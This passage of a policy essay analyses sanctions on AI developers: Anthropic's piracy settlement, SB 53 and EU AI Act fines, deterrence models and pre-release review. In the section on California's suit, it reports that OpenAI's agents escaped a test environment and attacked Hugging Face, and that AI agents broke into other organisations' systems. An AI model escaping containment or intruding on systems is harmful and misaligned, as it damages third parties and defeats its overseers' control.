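The settlement was about 155 times the price of the books in the class, but this ratio exaggerates the penalty because the class was much smaller than Anthropic's library. The class included only books with a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, some of them duplicates. Buying seven million books at $20 each would have cost about $140 million, and the settlement was still more than ten times that.

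Anthropic deposited the first $300 million after Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Another $750 million came due after final approval in July 2026, part of it ahead of schedule because the company had raised new funding. The last $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or sooner if the company raises more funding.

### Was it a cost of doing business?

The law firm MBHB warned in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Deal* (2025) that the settlement could make such payments look like "a negotiable cost of doing business". The settlement was about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time. Tod Cohen, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, called it a win for Anthropic because the company had to delete the data but not its models. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the payment was too small to threaten the company's competitive position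 (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*).

Anthropic was unprofitable, however, and the $1.5 billion settlement was 30 per cent of its annualised revenue at the time and more than a tenth of the $13 billion it had just raised. The company told a court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, because losing could have cost it up to $1 trillion. Ed Lee, the law professor who accused OpenAI of planning the outcry over Sora, told Nolan that a loss at trial could have ended the business.

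The trillion-dollar figure comes from multiplying about seven million copies by the $150,000 maximum. With the final list of works, a jury could have awarded at most $72 billion, still more than five times the money Anthropic had just raised. The danger was real, although Anthropic also had a reason to stress it that summer, when it was trying to overturn the class certification. Even a 10 per cent chance of paying the lower maximum of $30,000 per work would have had an expected cost of about $1.45 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic agreed to pay.

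However, a verdict near the maximum might not have survived an appeal. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, made this point when some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little. She noted that courts have repeatedly warned of constitutional limits on enormous totals of statutory damages, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

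In hindsight, pirating the books was a worse deal than buying them. "They should've just bought them," Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Bloomberg Government. Piracy may have looked better in June 2021. Discounted to that date at 30 per cent a year, the settlement instalments come to about $380 million before interest. If Anthropic had foreseen this exact settlement but put the chance of paying it at one in four, its expected sanction would have been about $95 million, less than the $140 million cost of new books. Buying second-hand copies would still have been cheaper if they cost $10 each. Nobody outside the company knows whether it estimated the odds of paying, or what estimate it used.

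"Cost of doing business" therefore describes Anthropic's ability to pay in 2025 better than its choice in 2021. It also suits a large company better than a small one. Luke McDonagh of the London School of Economics told Nolan that smaller firms might find $3,000 per work much harder to pay.

### Was there a head start?

It is hard to find evidence that the pirated books gave Anthropic a head start. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror datasets. The statement does not cover Books3, which was outside the class. Alsup complained that Anthropic had resisted disclosing which copies it trained on, so outsiders can't easily check the statement.

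Anthropic could have gained from the pirated books without using them to train a commercial model. Alsup found that the company had trained some models on parts of the pirated collections and had tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books. It became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to reach a world-class model. From this work it would have known what to buy in 2024, and deleting the files does not remove that knowledge.

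Meta's gain is easier to identify, because the company added pirated books to Llama's training data. But it also trained Llama on a great deal of other text, and nobody has shown how much worse the model would have been without the books. Chhabria guessed that if developers had to license books, they might "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money". He was imagining a rule that applied to every developer. A firm that complied alone could lose more, because it would fall behind its rivals.

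### What the settlement released and destroyed

The copyright owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, later conduct and books not on the list. Anthropic does not have to destroy any model, but it must destroy the files it took from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies, once it no longer has to preserve them as evidence.

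Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the works, as the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports. For most books to which the publisher still holds the rights, the publisher and author split the money equally by default.

Several appeals followed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a blog post for authors, reports two appeals in August by law firms seeking a share of the legal fees. These might not delay the payments to authors. On 31 August a class member appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, and the court told her to refile in the proper form. Her appeal could delay the payments substantially, because the settlement takes effect only after any appeal against its approval ends. Anthropic's deposits do not depend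 on that date, so a delay would hurt the authors without saving the company much.

About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Their success or failure will affect what Anthropic finally pays.

### Did developers change?

Anthropic changed first, without a court order. It began buying books in 2024, before the authors sued, apparently because it had become worried about the law. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore change a developer's conduct before the developer has paid anything. But Anthropic did not delete the pirated books it already had.

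The lawsuit against Meta changed the company's conduct less. Authors had sued in 2023, but Meta downloaded Anna's Archive in early 2024, and in January 2025 its data catalogue still listed the archive as approved for Llama 4, according to PayAuthors. Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025, when it began requiring a manager's approval. This reform was modest, because managers had apparently been involved in the earlier decisions.

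Van der Sar reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has admitted in court to using books from pirate libraries. These admissions are stronger evidence of a general practice than the Grok case, and they fit an equilibrium in which every developer takes the free books because the others do. OpenAI has also signed licensing deals worth millions of dollars with publishers, partly to avoid lawsuits, and Meta now has a licence with Fox Corporation. Lawyers disagree about whether the Anthropic settlement will lead to many more such deals.

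Alsup's ruling also let developers buy second-hand books and scan them, which is cheaper than licensing. Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so developers could stop pirating books without paying authors any more than before.

Anthropic's later conduct suggests that piracy was no longer necessary by 2024. Anthropic was buying books while Meta was downloading another pirate archive, and by September 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at $5 billion a year. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had already learned from its pirated library and had plenty of money by then. Anthropic's example shows that a rich developer could afford to comply, but a start-up in 2021 may have faced a harder choice.

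### The five points

| Point | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the rule was | The custom of paying for books was clear. Whether fair use could excuse pirated downloads was not, and two judges later disagreed. | The same, with a further dispute over whether uploading books through BitTorrent was lawful. |
| What the firm knew | It knew the libraries were pirated and later grew worried about the law, but kept the files. | It tried to license books, then chose LibGen after staff had taken the matter to Zuckerberg. |
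| What it gained, and for how long | Over seven million copies, most of them almost three years before it began buying books. It says that no commercial model was trained on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files. | Books for training Llama without the delay of licensing. Their effect on its revenue is unknown. |
| What it paid, and when | $1.5 billion plus interest, due between 2025 and 2027, four to six years after the LibGen download. | No damages in *Kadrey* so far, more than three years after the authors sued. Several claims remain open. |
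| What rivals did | Meta and OpenAI also used pirate libraries. Anthropic kept growing after it began to buy books, which suggests that a rich developer could comply. | Anthropic and OpenAI also used pirate libraries. Meta downloaded another one in the year that Anthropic began to buy books. |

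## Fines that grow: California's disclosure law and the EU AI Act

Anthropic made its first payment for pirated books more than four years after most of the downloads, partly because the authors had to discover the copying before they could sue. Two newer laws apply to a model from the day of its release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose models. California's maximum fine is the same for every company, while the European maximum grows with a company's sales. Neither law has a scale of fines that rises with each violation.

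### What California requires at release

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

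Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include the summary in the *system card*, the safety document that usually accompanies a model.

The developer largely chooses its own rules and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A breach is therefore harder to excuse, because a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can amend the framework before a launch.

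Violating California's disclosure law carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the maximum would have been 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that used $300 million of computing, that would have been $30 million and then $90 million. California's choice fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

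### The allegation about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, at first only to businesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race. Later that month the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times: with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and Astra.

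The allegation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53 and similar laws. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI had not published a tier for any of the three models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older *Preparedness Framework* and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

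The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI some defence. OpenAI promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", set out no tiers for manipulation, and called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It had also published an assessment of cyber risk under another name.

The lack of a published assessment for loss of control is harder to justify. The *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for it, according to the Midas Project, but OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that it currently estimates how likely and severe this risk is. If OpenAI made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the day of the launch. If it didn't make one, it may have broken the newer framework.

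In an earlier dispute, in February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards it had promised for models with high cyber risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording of its promise had been "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

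California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over a different matter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI disregarded its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. The attack happened during testing, so it wasn't a violation at launch. No public report of a penalty under SB 53 had appeared by early December 2026.

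California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident once against each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000. As in Virginia's suit over Grok, the total could be far larger if the court counted the people the company misled.

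### A million dollars beside the revenue

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it, or less than 18 hours of revenue. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year, like Anthropic in September 2025, takes in that much in under two hours.

Total revenue overstates the incentive to skip an assessment, however, because the developer saves only what the assessment would have cost. Writing a few paragraphs about loss of control takes little work, but a proper assessment might delay the launch or show that the model needs more safeguards. If a new model brings in a tenth of a developer's $5 billion annual revenue, each day of delay costs about $1.4 million, which is more than the maximum fine.

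In the launch game, both developers comply only when the expected sanction S is above $40 million. Even if payment were certain and immediate, California would need to prove more than 40 separate violations to exceed that figure. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear how a court would count them. Fines for three models would total at most $3 million if each model counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four risks counted separately for each model.

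The fine is also small compared with the harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent. If skipping an assessment raised the chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected damage would rise by $1 million, which is the maximum fine.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also inspect models and restrict their sale. It can separately fine a provider for refusing a request for information, which could matter if a company withheld evidence, as California alleges OpenAI did.

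The table compares the maximum fines, in dollars for California and euros for the EU.

| Yearly revenue | SB 53, per violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million | 15 million |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 150 million |
| 50 billion | 1 million | 1.5 billion |

These sums must also be discounted because payment is uncertain and delayed. With a 50 per cent chance of payment after three years and a discount rate of 30 per cent, a fine had to be about 176 million to make both developers in the launch game comply. Three per cent of turnover reaches that level only if a company sells more than about €5.9 billion a year. A company with sales of €1 billion faces a fine of at most €30 million, which is worth less than €7 million at launch. The European maximum could therefore deter the largest developers, but a fast-growing challenger that stood to gain a similar head start might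 still find a violation profitable.

The Commission appears to have imposed no fine under these powers in their first four months. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, so the first cases may not show how the Commission would treat a violation at launch.

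The Commission's slow progress against X under the Digital Services Act gives developers a reason to expect a long wait before any fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels.

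Late arrivals increased at the centres with the fine and settled at about twice their earlier level. These centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late about as often as when they had to pay. There was no similar change at the four comparison centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would react if they were often late, and they may have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Alternatively, they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Either way, abolishing the fine would not bring back the old attitude.

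A company has lawyers to calculate what a breach would cost, so it probably feels less guilt than a parent who has kept a teacher waiting. The first explanation applies to developers more easily. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework could not tell how badly regulators, employees and customers would react. A published maximum of $1 million removes some of that uncertainty, and a company that has paid might call the matter settled. There is no evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way. The company disputes the alleged violations, and it was also accused of breaking promises before they were legally binding.

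The fine in the experiment was tiny, so the result doesn't show that fines in general backfire. A fine of 500 shekels would presumably have made most parents arrive on time.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a *price* as money paid to do what is permitted, and a *sanction* as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A city that charges drivers to enter its centre is setting a price and doesn't object to those who pay, whereas a fine for drunk driving is a sanction because the city doesn't want people to drive drunk even if they are willing to pay.

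Cooter argued that officials should set a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and a sanction when they know what people should do but can't easily measure the harm. A price should equal the harm, while a sanction should be large enough that nearly everyone prefers to obey. Once a sanction is that large, its exact amount matters little.

A sanction suits the requirement to assess risks before release, because lawmakers have already decided that every large developer should make an assessment, and nobody can say how much harm one missing assessment does. But a fine of at most $1 million works more like a low price. Calling it a penalty may still influence employees or investors, but a developer that considers only the money will compare the fine with the cost of delay.

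### Closer inspection for past violators

Regulators often can't set fines as high as they would like. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, asked why most firms seemed to comply with American pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors visited rarely and seldom fined anyone. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from the same maximum fine by treating firms differently according to their past compliance.

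In Harrington's model there are two groups of firms. Those in good standing face few inspections and low fines, and those on what might be called a watch list face more of both. A firm in good standing that an inspector catches violating goes onto the list, and a firm on the list can earn its way off by passing an inspection. Suppose that complying costs $10 million a year and that the regulator uses these rules:

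| | Good standing | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an inspection | 10% | 40% |
| Fine for a violation | $10 million | $20 million |
| Expected fine per year | $1 million | $8 million |

Both expected fines are smaller than the cost of complying, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would always violate. But a firm on the list that violates also gives up a 40 per cent chance of returning to good standing. If it values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, good standing is worth about $16 million more to it than being on the list, because a firm in good standing can violate at little risk. Losing the chance to return therefore costs it about $6 million. With the expected fine of $8 million, violating would cost it about $14 million and save it only $10 million, so it complies.

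Once the firm is off the list, it starts violating again. While it is in good standing, a violation costs it an expected $1 million in fines and about $1.5 million for the risk of returning to the list, far less than the $10 million it saves. Over many years, the firm complies about a fifth of the time. If passing an inspection restored good standing only one time in four, the firm would comply half the time.

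The watch list therefore gets some compliance from a firm that would otherwise never comply, but it doesn't prevent the first violation. A firm that plans to obey the rules while on the list pays $10 million a year there, the same as obeying would cost it in good standing, so the threat of being listed doesn't deter it. In this model, a firm complies permanently only if the expected fine in good standing is larger than the cost of complying.

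Complying half the time may be a large improvement for a factory that could pollute every year for decades, but an AI developer may need to break the rules only once, at the launch that decides who leads the market.

### The first offence and the head start

The launch game shows how developers might respond to an escalating penalty. Suppose there are two launches a year apart, and the expected sanction is $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. A violation at the first launch goes on the developer's record before the second. The discount rate is 30 per cent, and each launch has the same payoffs as the original game.

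At the second launch, a developer with a record complies, because $60 million is more than it could gain. A developer with a clean record faces only $20 million, so it violates whatever its rival does. The total value of both launches, in millions of dollars, therefore depends on what each developer does at the first:

| | B complies at first launch | B violates at first launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies at first launch** | A 158, B 158 | A 162, B 174 |
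| **A violates at first launch** | A 174, B 162 | A 152, B 152 |

If A expects B to comply at the first launch, A does best by violating. If A expects B to violate, A does better to comply and keep its record clean. B will then have a record and have to comply at the second launch, where A can be the only violator. So the developers take turns violating, each when it faces only the lower fine for a first offence.

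Escalation reduces violations here from four to two, since both developers would violate at both launches if S were a constant $20 million. But every launch still has a violator, which gets the full head start. If some launches were worth more than others, each developer would have a reason to save its first offence for a more valuable one.

In practice, enforcement may be too slow to achieve even this. The Midas Project's three allegations from the summer concern models that OpenAI released within about three months, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was only seven months old when the Midas Project made them. Because there was no ruling on any of these, OpenAI would have had no violations on record when Astra launched, even under SB 1047's escalating penalties. Penalties that rise with past violations also do little to restrain new companies, which have no record.

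### Penalties that reach the first launch

A daily penalty grows while the violation continues, so even a first launch can lead to a very large total from modest daily fines. At $1 million a day, a missing risk assessment would cost $90 million after 90 days. A daily penalty also gives a developer that has already broken the rule a reason to withdraw the feature early. Under a single fixed fine, the developer gains nothing by doing so unless the regulator promises leniency. SB 53 doesn't provide for daily penalties, though a future amendment could.

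A developer that withdraws a feature after a month but keeps $30 million of the value of its head start is harder to deter. An expected penalty above $1 million a day would cancel that gain. With a 50 per cent chance of payment and a three-year delay, the fine would have to be about $4.4 million a day and run from the day of launch. If it ran only from an official warning, the developer could withdraw the feature the day the warning arrived, pay nothing and keep the new users.

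A daily penalty that starts with a warning would still help when a company only partly backs down, as xAI did with Grok. If an authority had found the remaining private features unlawful, a daily fine would have given xAI a continuing reason to remove them.

A record of violations can also deter the first one if it keeps costing a company money after the company starts obeying the rules. The regulator could require past violators to pay for outside audits or to report more often, for every product they release. Suppose the expected fine for a first violation is $20 million, half the amount needed to deter it in the launch game. At a discount rate of 30 per cent, a permanent cost of just over $6 million a year would make up the difference. If the record expired after three years, the cost would have to be about $11 million a year.

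A developer's record of past violations should carry over to its new products, or each new app would start with a clean record. The record should also follow the developer's owner, because otherwise a merger like that of xAI and SpaceX could erase it, and a large company could avoid it by putting each risky product in a new subsidiary. SB 53 already includes affiliates' revenue in its test for whether a developer is large, and lawmakers could count affiliates' past violations in the same way.

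None of this deters a company that expects to go bankrupt before it has to pay, although the cost of audits would affect it sooner than a fine would.

### Unclear rules and lawful launches

Very large fines might also stop legal launches. A law-abiding developer may still worry that a court will read an unclear rule against it. Suppose it puts that chance at 10 per cent and would have to pay $176 million three years later. At a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, the risk costs it about $8 million today. It would therefore cancel any lawful product that it expected to earn less than that, but would still launch one worth $40 million.

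Fines based on total turnover make this problem worse for small products at big companies. A company with sales of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion even if the product is a minor feature. Under the same assumptions, the risk costs it about €68 million, which is more than many features will earn. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, but a cautious legal department may plan for it.

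Uncertainty can also weaken deterrence, because a company breaking the rule may hope that a court will read it leniently. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that an unclear standard can lead people to take either too much care or too little. Raising the fine would make over-cautious companies even more cautious, so clarifying the rule is usually the better first step.

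SB 53 is unusual because each developer writes most of the rules it must follow. OpenAI, for example, could have removed the ambiguity in its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A bigger fine would therefore be unlikely to stop many lawful launches, but it might lead developers to promise less. They could fill their frameworks with phrases like "where appropriate and practicable", or leave out any commitment an outsider could check. To raise the fine without this effect, California would probably also have to specify what a framework must promise. Courts could help by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts.

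Regulators could offer to tell developers in advance whether a planned feature is legal. They could also keep the largest fines for deliberate violations, as American copyright law sets a higher maximum for wilful infringement. A developer that had asked in good faith, or had a reasonable case that its feature was legal, would then risk much less than one that knew it was probably breaking the rule.

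Escalating fines are fairest when a rule is unclear, because the first ruling settles what the rule means and a company that repeats the violation can no longer claim to have misunderstood it. In such cases, a daily penalty could run from the date of the ruling instead of the launch. Escalating fines might have been appropriate for OpenAI's use of copyrighted characters in Sora, but the ban on sexualised images of children was already clear, so there was no reason to set a low fine for a first violation.

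## Review before release: drug approval and US access to frontier models

Even if a daily fine starts at launch, a developer can gain users first and pay later. Under review before release, an authority checks a product before the public can use it, which could keep the forbidden feature from reaching users. American drug companies have worked under such a system for decades. In June 2026 the US government began something similar for the most capable AI models, though it called the arrangement voluntary.

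### When checking beforehand beats suing afterwards

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether safety rules or lawsuits control a risk better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts all of these except the running costs into a model. A firm spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do harm $h$. Society wants the firm to minimise $x + p(x)h$. A firm with assets $y$ that faces a chance $q$ of being sued instead minimises

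$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y),$$

so it takes too little care whenever it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full. An authority can demand more care directly. But it doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

Suppose that spending $x$ million dollars on care leaves a $1/(1+x)$ chance of an accident. An accident would do $100 million of harm at a safer firm and $400 million at a riskier one, and each firm could pay for the harm it caused. The table is in millions of dollars.

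| Arrangement | Safer firm spends | Riskier firm spends | Average cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 19 | 29.0 |
| One standard for both | 14.8 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Liability, 25% chance of a lawsuit | 4 | 9 | 36.5 |
| Liability, 64% chance of a lawsuit | 7 | 15 | 29.8 |
| Liability at 64%, plus a standard of 9 | 9 | 15 | 29.5 |

The standard does better than liability if the chance of a lawsuit is below about 52 per cent. Above that, using both works best, and the standard can be lower than if it were used alone because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the riskier firm more careful. Shavell proved that this holds generally unless firms are so unlikely to pay that liability adds nothing.

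These conditions favour liability for some AI launches and review before release for others. Developers usually know their products better than officials do, which favours liability. But an official could have discovered what Grok would do to a photograph just by prompting it. The largest developers can pay the damages that courts have considered so far, but a start-up often can't, and even a large company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

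Of the conditions, the chance of a lawsuit varies most. The owners of almost half a million books sued Anthropic as one class, while a woman whose photograph Grok altered may never have seen the result, or may be unable to afford a lawyer. Shavell gives widely dispersed harm as one reason that firms escape lawsuits. Liability has lower running costs than review, because courts act only when somebody sues but reviewers have to examine harmless products too. On balance, the conditions support review for tools that could humiliate strangers or cause a catastrophe. They offer much less support for review to prevent the copying of cartoon characters, because the owners have lawyers and can sue.

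Review may also be needed because a developer can prefer not to know about a risk. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only after launch and a firm that must divide its resources between finishing its product and looking for harm. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown. Finding a harm would then only get the firm fined, so it doesn't look. When firms compete for a whole market, each looks less than a monopolist would, although several firms together may still discover more. The model is about products that are hard to change after launch, so it fits a social network better than a chatbot feature that the developer can switch off in a day.

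### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

An authority can use more than one tool. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; revised and published in 2022) compares approval before launch, forced withdrawal after it, and liability for harm. In the paper's model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before launch. After launch, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

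Suppose that each year a good product does society 10 units of good and a bad one does 30 units of harm. The expected value is zero when there is a 75 per cent chance that the product is good. An ideal planner might launch the product only once that chance reached 90 per cent, and withdraw it only if the chance later fell below 65 per cent. The bar for launch is higher than 75 per cent because tests can settle doubts without hurting the public, and the bar for staying on the market is lower because a product in use keeps producing evidence. If the tests went badly enough, the planner would abandon the product.

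A firm that earns the same from good and bad products would launch at once and never withdraw. The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm:

- If the firm captures all of the benefit, making it pay for all of the harm is enough, because it then makes the same choices as the planner.
- If a modest share goes to others, the authority should set approval and withdrawal at the planner's levels and add some liability. Without liability, the firm would keep testing hopeless products in case one got through.
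- If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, the authority should approve leniently and protect the firm from lawsuits, because otherwise it might not develop the product.

These results rest on strong assumptions: test results are public, customers don't react to bad news, courts collect whatever the firm owes, the authority wants what is best for society, and there is only one firm, so there is no race. The assumption about customers fits Grok fairly well, since many of those harmed weren't the ones making the images, but the assumption that test results are public doesn't fit, because the reported warnings from X's safety staff stayed inside the company. If courts collect late or not at all, liability is less effective and more depends on approval. The argument for protecting vaccine makers doesn't extend to a tool that makes undressed images of strangers, because the tool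 doesn't benefit people who don't use it.

Withdrawal is also less useful when a launch is hard to undo. An AI developer can remove a feature quickly, but it can't recall images users have already copied. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are hard to reverse and whose effects become clear only after they begin. They work out when an authority should promise not to reopen its decision.

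### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

Review delays one product at a time, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might prove disastrous. In their model, some industries can't switch back to the old technology if disaster strikes. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so adoption should start in the industries where the damage would be smallest and extend to the others later.

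In the example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. Half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Firms adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else.

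Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so the 40 years should not be read as a recommended waiting period for a chatbot. They assume that the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is small, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few industries use the technology. If people discover misuse only by watching users, they learn nothing by waiting, and a small trial might be better. Henry and colleagues assume instead that nobody learns anything without testing or launching. A 30-day delay is therefore worthwhile only if someone uses that time to examine the model.

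Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a more limited policy of barring only the most harmful uses until the risk has fallen. A uniform tax across industries can't always achieve this, because the uses that do the most harm to society may do little harm to the firms that profit from them. For Grok, the equivalent would have been to hold back only the editing of real people's photographs.

### What drug approval takes away

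American law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective for its intended use. Before then, with limited exceptions, patients can get the drug only by joining a clinical trial. Henry and colleagues describe how the FDA examines evidence from several phases of trials and agrees on the label with the company. The FDA can later request a new label or order a recall.

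Approval removes the reward for launching early, because a company that skips a trial can't sell the drug any sooner. Companies still profit from being first, but to get there they must produce convincing evidence before their rivals do. They are therefore still tempted to cut corners within the trials, a situation that *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* models as a prisoner's dilemma.

Drugs take 12 years on average from pre-clinical testing to approval, and medical devices take three to seven. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $1 billion of revenue that arrives in 12 years is worth about $320 million today. Approval isn't responsible for the whole delay, since a careful company would run many of the trials anyway. Delay also harms patients. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, each unnecessary year of waiting means 1,000 more deaths.

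Regulators can allow a harmful product or block a safe one. Figueroa and colleagues cite the American ban on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, as a precaution that prevented great harm. They count the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners as a mistake, because there was little evidence of harm in countries that allowed them. Officials have a reason to err towards delay, because victims of a bad drug can identify themselves, but usually nobody can tell who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner.

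The FDA finds it harder to monitor a drug once it is on the market, because reports of side effects are patchy. Lawsuits against drug companies are rare unless the company withheld information. The manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx was accused of failing to report evidence of harm that emerged after approval, and the case led to large damages. Liability for withholding information protects the review, because reviewers depend on what the company tells them. Reviewers of AI models would need similar protection against a developer that hid its staff's warnings.

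Approval doesn't always protect a company from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that patients could still sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. It had ruled the other way on a medical device a year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A law on AI review would also have to settle whether approval blocks lawsuits. If the review tests only whether a model can help hackers, passing it shouldn't protect the developer from a privacy lawsuit.

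### Washington's voluntary review

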